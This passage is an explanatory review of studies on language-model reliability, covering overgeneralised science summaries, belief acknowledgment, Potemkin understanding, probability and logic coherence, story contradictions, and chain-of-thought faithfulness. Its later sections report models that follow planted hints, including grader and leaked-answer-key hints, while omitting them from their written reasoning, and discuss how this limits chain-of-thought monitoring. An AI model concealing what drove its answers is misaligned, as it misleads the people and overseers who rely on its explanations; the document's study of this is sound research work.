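Nobody appears to have published results for models released after March 2026. Those models very probably do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months. Meanwhile, anyone who gives a model a ledger to work on can use ordinary software to compare the entries and totals before and after.

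### Summaries that go further than the study

A summary has to leave something out, and it may leave out the words that limited a claim. One study reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The change from past to present tense turned a result about the study's participants into a general claim about coffee.

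In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three changes in meaning: from the past tense to the present, from a limited group to a whole category, and from a finding to a recommendation. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, all from leading journals. A text counted as general if it contained at least one claim in the broader form.

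The next table covers the 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% already contained a general claim. Some models were tested both with a plain request for a summary and with a request that included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | General claims, plain request | General claims, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
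| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, though they stress that the idea is untested. Alternatively, the request may have produced longer summaries, which are more likely to contain at least one general claim. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 worked better, cutting the odds of a general claim by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7.

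Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The evidence supports this well for Claude 2, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made general claims twice as often as the abstracts did. That was only one percentage point less often than ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers count among the models that overgeneralise. They classify the two models differently only because ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the abstracts was statistically significant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was not.

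Specialists had already summarised the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the researchers could compare the models' summaries with human ones. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the specialists' odds of making a general claim. Peters and Chin-Yee call this "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates the difference in probability when the event is common. If 30% of the specialists' summaries contained a general claim, their odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, which is a probability of 2.08/3.08, or 68%, so the models would be a little more than twice as likely to generalise. The specialists were also writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

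Not every change counted as an overgeneralisation would mislead a reader. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers where the abstract had "was associated", and kept the restriction to adults with obesity. Few readers would act differently because of the change in tense. Llama 3.3 made a much larger change to a finding about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial had found that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, many of whom were already taking other treatment. Llama called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers scored both summaries as overgeneralised. They judged only whether the broader claims appeared in the original text, not whether they were true.

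In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople, 240 experts and two newer models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, how widely they thought such findings applied. The findings were stated without "some" or "most", as in "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought the findings applied more widely than most scientists did. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings, but both models gave higher ones.

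A model can therefore broaden a finding by removing its limits, and a lay reader can then broaden it further by taking the result more generally than a scientist would. But rating a sentence is a different task from writing a summary, and nobody seems to have repeated the 4,900-summary test with 2026 models.

Machine-learning abstracts have also become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. Models may be removing signs of doubt when they help with the writing. But the study compares time periods, not abstracts written with and without AI, so a change in what conferences reward could also explain the drop.

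### Acknowledging a false belief

A model can also change the meaning of a statement of belief. Suppose a patient says "I believe these tablets are making my hair fall out", but the tablets aren't the cause. An assistant that lists hair loss as a side effect in the patient's notes has presented the belief as fact. If it instead writes that the patient doesn't believe this, it has misreported the patient, and the doctor may need to know about the belief because it is false.

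*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test that can detect the second error. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. Half of the claims are false, but the correct answer is always yes. Other questions are about a third person, as in "Mary believes that X".

A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), newer models, starting with GPT-4o, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false. For beliefs held by a third person, such as Mary, the difference was only 1.6%. The gaps for older models were 38.6% and 15.5%, so the newer models had improved a lot on third-person beliefs but very little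 on the user's. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the newer models acknowledged 95% of false third-person beliefs and 62.6% of false first-person ones.

When asked whether the claims were true, the newer models judged more than 91% of them correctly. Their typical mistake with beliefs was to correct the user. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reported the reverse, that all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". The mix-up is understandable, because most people would want an assistant to challenge a false belief.

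Correcting the user may not have been a failure. People who have just stated a belief don't need to ask whether they hold it, so a helpful listener will look for the nearest sensible question, which is whether the belief is right. The question about Mary needs no reinterpretation, because people often want to know what somebody else thinks. This difference could explain most of the gap between the results for Mary and for the user.

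The verb may also contribute. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, a 2026 study of 41 open models, found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than when a story conveys his knowledge indirectly. This effect can't explain why models do better with Mary, though, since "Mary believes" should have the same effect.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, provide better evidence that models answer a different question from the one asked. They gave ten open models the first-person task with 18 expressions in place of "I believe". With "I seriously doubt that X", the models correctly answered yes 69% of the time when X was false, but 54% when it was true. This reverses the usual pattern, as we would expect if the models were judging whether the user was right, because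 it is right to doubt a false claim.

The researchers then added an instruction not to check the facts. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the models' average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37%. Most of the failure with these verbs therefore seems to come from how the models interpreted the question, although they still got about a fifth of the false claims wrong when told not to check the facts.

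The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. When a model checked the claim in its chain of thought, it answered correctly for 25% of the false claims, compared with 76% when it didn't check. Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the claim while they answered. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs instead of 59%, and became only slightly worse at judging whether claims were true. The other nine models showed little or no consistent improvement.

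Some of the errors are easier to defend than others. The gap between true and false claims was largest, at 50 percentage points, for "I vaguely remember that X". In ordinary English, remembering something implies that it is true, so nobody can remember that Rome is in Spain. A model that answers no may be interpreting the verb correctly. Being certain doesn't imply being right, yet the gap for "I am certain" was 49 points. The five largest models also did much worse when users said they were 100% confident of a false claim than when they said they were 80% confident, perhaps because a user who is both sure and wrong seems most in need of correction.

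In conversation, a model could avoid the dilemma by replying that the user believes X but that X is false. KaBLE's three options don't include that answer. An instruction to record beliefs without checking them would be sensible for medical notes or meeting minutes. Nguyen and Salim warn that in a general assistant, the same instruction could suppress corrections that users need. They tested the instruction only in single messages and on open models, so it may work less well in a long conversation or with a commercial assistant.

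## Correct definitions and contradictory judgments

A model that fails to acknowledge a user's false belief may have answered a different question from the one asked. That explanation is less plausible when a model's own answers conflict. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem so that it rhymed with "out", and chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

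Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this failure after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

### Defining a concept and using it

A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and also write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that only a person who has understood the concept would answer correctly. If S is the keystone, f(x) is the model's verdict on an item x and f\*(x) is the correct verdict, then a model has Potemkin understanding when

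f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f(x) ≠ f\*(x) for some other x

In the experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether given examples fitted the concept, produce its own example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table shows how often the models failed.

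| Model | Judging examples | Producing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published rates for judging examples are twice as high, because the researchers doubled them so that 100% would mean guessing. The table reverses this. (Mancoridis and colleagues print a lower overall rate for this task in the conference proceedings, but it doesn't match the average of the seven models.)

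Some of the tasks required more than understanding. When producing examples, the models failed about 71% of the time in game theory but only 16% of the time with psychological biases. A game theory prompt might ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and exactly four outcomes that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. An economics student who understands Pareto optimality could easily get that wrong. The task of judging examples of the biases had a different problem, because the correct answer was whatever most of three psychologists thought about posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

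### Would people do better?

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people, and a model that can define a haiku but not write one has failed in a way people often do. The post also criticises the lack of a human comparison group and the doubling of failure rates. However, it wrongly halves every figure, when the researchers had doubled only the rates for judging examples. It therefore gives the failure rates for producing and editing as 20% instead of 40%.

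Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks are not too hard for people, and give examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme is a convincing example, but the researchers selected these cases, so we can't tell from them how many of the other failures were equally strange. In another analysis, the researchers required a model to judge several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Its later answers were only modestly more reliable under this stricter test, which partly answers the complaint that a definition alone is too weak a test.

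Some evidence from another task supports the idea that models have their own kinds of misunderstanding. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and models gave for puzzles made of coloured grids. Some rules fitted the puzzle but weren't the intended ones. Models referred to objects much less in these rules than in the intended ones, while people did not. This doesn't show how well people would do on the 32 concepts. The post's author guesses that people would fail less than 20 to 30% of the time, which seems reasonable for haikus and less so for payoff tables. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would show how often they fail.

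### Rejecting one's own examples

A test that compares a model's answers only with each other avoids some of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%. On game theory, Claude did no better than chance. The other seven models contradicted themselves between 2% and 10% of the time.

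The researchers conclude that the failures reflect incoherence inside the models. That explanation fits GPT-4o and Claude, but DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time and still failed about a quarter of the judging tasks and half of the editing tasks. Its errors probably had another cause, such as a consistent misunderstanding or the difficulty of the task.

In another version, each model wrote and answered new questions related to ones it had already answered correctly, then graded its own answers. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked this wrong. On average, the models' grades were wrong 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also accept a wrong answer without anyone noticing. But the instructions could have caused some of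 the errors. The grader was supposed to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, which encourages it to reject good ones. This might explain why o3-mini contradicted itself on 2% of its own examples but graded 33% of the answers wrongly.

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on 2026 models, which very probably do better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model states a correct algorithm and then doesn't follow it. Its remedy is to have a separate program run the algorithm. This works for sorting a list, but no program can decide whether a Reddit post shows the sunk cost fallacy.

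*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly describes models that explain how to compare decimals but can't do it reliably, and attributes this to the way language models are built. The self-rejection results suggest that training matters too. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, and R1 contradicted itself less than a third as often as V3, although it was worse at editing.

### Probabilities that should add up

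A model's answers can also conflict when they are numbers. Let X be "the parcel arrives tomorrow" and Z be "the parcel left the depot today". Since Z is either true or false, the law of total probability says that

P(X) = P(X|Z) × P(Z) + P(X|not Z) × P(not Z)

Suppose a model thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the parcel has left. It gives the parcel a 0.8 chance of arriving tomorrow if it has left and a 0.2 chance if it hasn't. These answers imply

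P(X) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38

If the model gives 0.55 when asked directly about tomorrow, its answers are incoherent and at least one of the four must be wrong, though the calculation can't show which. A direct answer of 0.38 could still be wrong, since all four answers could rest on a bad guess about the depot.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models this way in October. It checked whether ordinary models already avoid the inconsistencies that Scientist AI, a design from the organisation LawZero, penalises in training. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The model sees how often each source has been right and has to judge whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 26% that the Gazette is careful, 11% that the plant closes if the Gazette is careful, and 37% that it closes if the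 Gazette is careless. Together these give a 31% chance of closure. Potash asked each question separately, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the implied one in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). In the parcel example,

log(0.55 / 0.45) − log(0.38 / 0.62) = 0.20 − (−0.49) = 0.69

Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The error in the next table is the distance between the direct answer and the true probability, on the same scale.

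| Model | Average gap | Average error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly coherent on the simpler items when the text stated every probability. The gaps were largest on items with several linked claims and probabilities described only in words, such as "most sources are careful", where they averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

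Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini had the same average gap, but much of it persisted under every wording, so asking again would not remove that part.

One error by DeepSeek resembles Potemkin understanding. A laboratory had charged some batteries slowly and others fast, and DeepSeek was asked how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if charged slowly. It correctly gave the share of batteries from each of two production lines and each line's success rate with slow charging, which together imply the right answer, 60.5%. But its direct answer was 67.35%, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Most of those came from the line that did better with slow charging.

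### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning was not associated with more coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek wrote over 30 times as much as either and came third. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Responses to the wordings that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13.

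Potash ran each model at only one effort setting, so the comparison covers only the variation that occurred at that setting and doesn't show that reasoning is useless. A better test would run the same model with reasoning off, short and long.

Within every model, less coherent answers, meaning those with larger gaps, tended to have larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). Depending on the model, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for gaps above 0.5 as for gaps of 0.1 or less, although GPT had only two gaps above 0.5 and Opus only four. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

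A large gap is therefore a useful warning for someone who doesn't know the right answer, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. A small gap is weaker evidence that an answer is accurate, since even answers with gaps of 0.1 or less had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41.

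### Coherence through silence

A model must answer a probability question with a number, but in a logic test it can avoid contradicting itself by never endorsing anything. Suppose it reads that all mammals are warm-blooded, that no reptiles are, and that a gecko is a reptile. If it says that neither "a gecko is a mammal" nor "a gecko is not a mammal" follows, it has missed an easy inference but has not endorsed contradictory conclusions.

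Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, proposed a way to detect this in June. They ask a model whether a conclusion φ follows from the premises, then whether its negation ¬φ follows. If p(φ) and p(¬φ) are the probabilities that the model answers yes, then

contradiction = max(0, p(φ) + p(¬φ) − 1)

commitment = p(φ) + p(¬φ)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.05 to both statements, its commitment is 0.10 and its contradiction score is 0. If it assigns 0.85 to both, its commitment is 1.70 and its contradiction score is 0.70. The contradiction score is zero whenever commitment is 1 or less, even if the model's reasoning is bad.

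Commitment also doesn't show whether a model has chosen a side, since a model that assigns 0.5 to both φ and ¬φ has a commitment of exactly 1 and no contradiction. Mohammad and Hasan therefore also count decisions. A model has decided that φ is true if p(φ) is at least 0.6 and exceeds p(¬φ) by at least 0.1. It has decided that φ is false if the reverse holds, and otherwise its answer is "uncertain". The table shows the results for four small models on 204 logic problems.

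| Model | Average contradiction | Average commitment | Problems decided | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.025 | 0.115 | 7.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.166 | 0.674 | 30.9% | 40.2% |
| Phi-2 | 0.195 | 1.164 | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.698 | 1.698 | 79.4% | 34.3% |

Qwen2.5-3B contradicted itself least, by a wide margin, but it decided only 15 of the 204 problems. TinyLlama tended to answer yes to everything and contradicted itself on every problem. Their overall accuracy is similar because "uncertain" is the correct answer to 62 of the problems, so a model that never decided anything would score 30%.

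Declining to decide is sometimes right. If some students study every night and Maria is a student, it doesn't follow that Maria studies every night, or that she doesn't. The question is whether each conclusion follows, so the correct answer is no both times, not the moderate probabilities that Mohammad and Hasan expect from an ideal model. The ideal commitment for this problem is therefore 0, and a perfect reasoner would average about 0.70 over all 204 problems, not 1. Qwen2.5-3B's 0.115 is still far too low. It decided 6% of the true conclusions, 8% of the false ones and 3% of the uncertain ones, so it withheld judgment almost regardless of the problem.

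Accuracy tests have the opposite fault of rewarding guesses, as Kalai and colleagues found. A fair test has to report both how often a model answers and how often its answers are right. Mohammad and Hasan tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so their results give little evidence of how often current commercial models avoid errors by not answering.

### Contradictions in stories

A story can contradict itself without any single sentence being false or impossible. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from a psychology study of human readers. The stories in each pair differ only in a middle passage. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans in both stories. In one story, the reader has already learned that he is going to a formal restaurant, while nothing in the other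 conflicts with the jeans.

The researchers looked for internal signals of the contradiction in two ways. They measured perplexity, which reflects how improbable the critical sentence is according to the model. They also used a probe, a simple program trained to distinguish the two versions using the model's internal state. Separately, they asked the models directly whether the story was coherent. The table shows how accurately each method distinguished the two versions.

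| Model | Perplexity of the critical sentence | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's answer about coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 85.0% | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9% | 80.0% | 68.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 84.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 51.7% |
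| Qwen3 8B | 77.2% | 84.2% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

The models' ratings on a seven-point scale were often almost useless. Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 for coherence and the contradictory ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 6.47 and 4.61. (The published gaps between the ratings do not match these averages.)

A probe reading the models' internal signals at the critical sentence was more accurate than the models' own answers, but the comparison favours the probe. The researchers knew which sentence to examine and had trained the probe on labelled stories, while the models had to find the contradiction without help. At the end of the story, where the models give their answers, the probe averaged about 70% accuracy and the answers 67%. For two of the six models, the answers were more accurate than the probe.

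The signals may also not be specific to contradictions. de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected surprise, which is common in good, coherent stories. Testing the probe on stories with surprising but consistent events would show which of the two it detects.

The researchers also found that models were more sensitive to conflicts with a setting, such as jeans at a formal restaurant, than to conflicts with a character, such as a vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger. The probe results support this, but the perplexity results are less clear. In the original 18 pairs, setting conflicts raised Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity from 16.0 to 31.3, and character conflicts raised it from 6.3 to 11.7. The increase for settings is larger in absolute terms, but perplexity nearly doubled in both cases. In Qwen2.5 72B, the proportional increase was larger for characters.

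Written reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. Qwen3 8B told the stories apart fairly well, but R1-Distill-Llama 8B did little better than chance. Qwen3 also raised false alarms, such as calling it "a bit odd" that a character who goes for walks also does other workouts before and after them.

If the signal does fade as the story continues, asking the model about each passage as it comes should reveal more contradictions than asking for one rating at the end. De Langis and colleagues did not try this. The information may also still be available to the model in its earlier states, which a probe at the last word would miss.

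## Explanations that do not match how the answer was reached

A chain of thought is a kind of attribution because it presents the answer as the result of the written steps. Comparing a model's answers can reveal contradictory judgments, but an explanation can be fully consistent with an answer and still be wrong about how the model reached it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps in which a cosine came to 0.8, and arrived at 4. But its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4, choosing 0.8 because 4/5 is 0.8. The written steps therefore presented 4 as the result of a calculation, when the model had taken it from the prompt.

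The mismatch can also occur when the prompt contains no hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Most textbooks teach that method, and it is probably the most common one in the model's training text.

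### Silent correction

Sometimes the text alone shows that a model used something it did not write down. In an illustration by Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It miscalculates the longest side as 16 cm, but later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the change. The correct length is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the model's final answer of 30 cm is right, although its written steps lead to 33 cm.

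The 13 must have come from outside the written working, perhaps from memory, since this triangle is a standard school example. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents such silent corrections in answers to ordinary questions, according to Barez and colleagues. The explanation still has some value, because the model may well have used the step about adding three sides. But grading only the final answer will miss the error, and a reader who takes the side length from the working will get the wrong length of 16.

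### The hint test

Few researchers can trace a model's internal activity, so most use a test that needs only its text:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, usually wrong, option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

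disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six types of hint and found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test with reworded hints on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The table shows the rates for five of the hint types.

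| Type of hint | What the prompt contains | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag gives this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The grading program expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

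The sixth type put the hinted option first in the list and changed too few answers to give a useful rate. Across the other five types, the average rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Parameter count explained little of the difference between models.

These higher rates don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment, and that the model may have changed.

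The measured rate of acknowledgment depends heavily on how acknowledgment is defined. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any reasoning that contained certain phrases as acknowledgment, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the first method and 97.3% with the second. Apparently the tested models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as the reason for their answer.

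People who read only the final answer learn much less about how the model reached it. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this difference as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one option, which they could do without giving reasons.

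Some of the switches may not have been due to the hint, since Young also counted changes from one wrong answer to another. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason more faithfully, uses a stricter test. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and makes them open-ended so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

Newer commercial models still use hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), tested 11 models on questions they could answer correctly at least half the time. When given a simple hint toward a wrong answer, GPT-5.5 chose that answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer with no hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was 3 points. These figures also depend on how often a model follows the hint, so they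 do not measure disclosure alone. But among answers that followed the hint, GPT-5.5 also had the highest rate of concealment.

Training a model to reason seems to help. According to Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time in one experiment, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

Suppose a model chooses B only when the prompt contains the professor's opinion, but its explanation never mentions the professor. The opinion very probably influenced the answer, so the explanation omits a cause. The written steps may also have influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one.

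To separate the two, they took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that did not mention it. They then gave the model this reasoning together with the original question, without the hint, and calculated

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | question, reasoning written without it)

For the professor hint, the effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The hint changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. However, a chain of thought often states its conclusion, and a model that reads "so the answer is B" may simply copy the B. Removing such statements before the swap would be a stronger test of the steps themselves.

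Zaman and Srivastava also asked for many explanations of the same answer. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with the metadata hint. The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

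1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

So the model can mention the professor, but someone who reads a single explanation will usually not find out.

The model that judged these explanations was also poor at identifying which ones acknowledged a hint. Only 36% of the explanations it marked as acknowledging a hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the explanations that acknowledged one. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests, but not this one, on explanations without any hint words and reached the same conclusions.

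### Changing one step

Another kind of test changes the reasoning instead of the question. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published in February, took correct chains of thought and introduced an error into one step, such as changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". They deleted everything after that step and measured how strongly the model still favoured the correct answer over the best wrong one. If that margin is m,

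loss of confidence = (m before − m after) / |m before| × 100

A margin that falls from 4 to 1 gives a loss of 75. If it rises from 4 to 5, the loss is −25, meaning that the damaged reasoning made the model more confident in the correct answer. (The published formula first divides both margins by a constant, which cancels out.)

The three small models, with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, each did school arithmetic, bracket matching and simple logic. In arithmetic, the average loss was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1, and 61 for Gemma 2. In logic, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of the logic problems right, evidently without needing its written reasoning.

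Ye and colleagues conclude that a step's influence peaks 70 to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps have little or negative effect. The table shows where the peaks occurred.

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Brackets | 12 | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
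| Logic | 16 | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks are between 70 and 85%. In two cases the last step mattered most, so there were no later steps to ignore. The range fairly describes the average, but it is not a rule for where one can stop reading. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the rest of the chain also makes the scores hard to interpret, because a small loss may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

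The last line of a solution can also distort such tests. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on worked arithmetic solutions. Introducing errors into the final third lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", but by only 4 points when that line was removed. The model was mostly copying the stated answer. When correct working ended with a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer at least 63% of the time, compared with about 1% for a model with 32 billion. Results from small models may therefore be a poor guide to large ones.

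Other evidence also suggests that late reasoning steps often have little effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that several families of reasoning models typically settled on an answer well before they stopped writing. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55%, with almost no loss of performance.

Removing one step at a time can make useful reasoning appear to have no effect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that on 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. But reasoning is often redundant, as *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) points out, and a model can recover the answer from the remaining steps. If a chain of thought works out a dose twice, deleting only one of the calculations won't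 change the answer, even though deleting both might.

### When the model has to write it out

A common reply is that these findings mostly come from tasks a model can do without writing out any steps. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so on harder problems at least part of the real reasoning should appear in the text.

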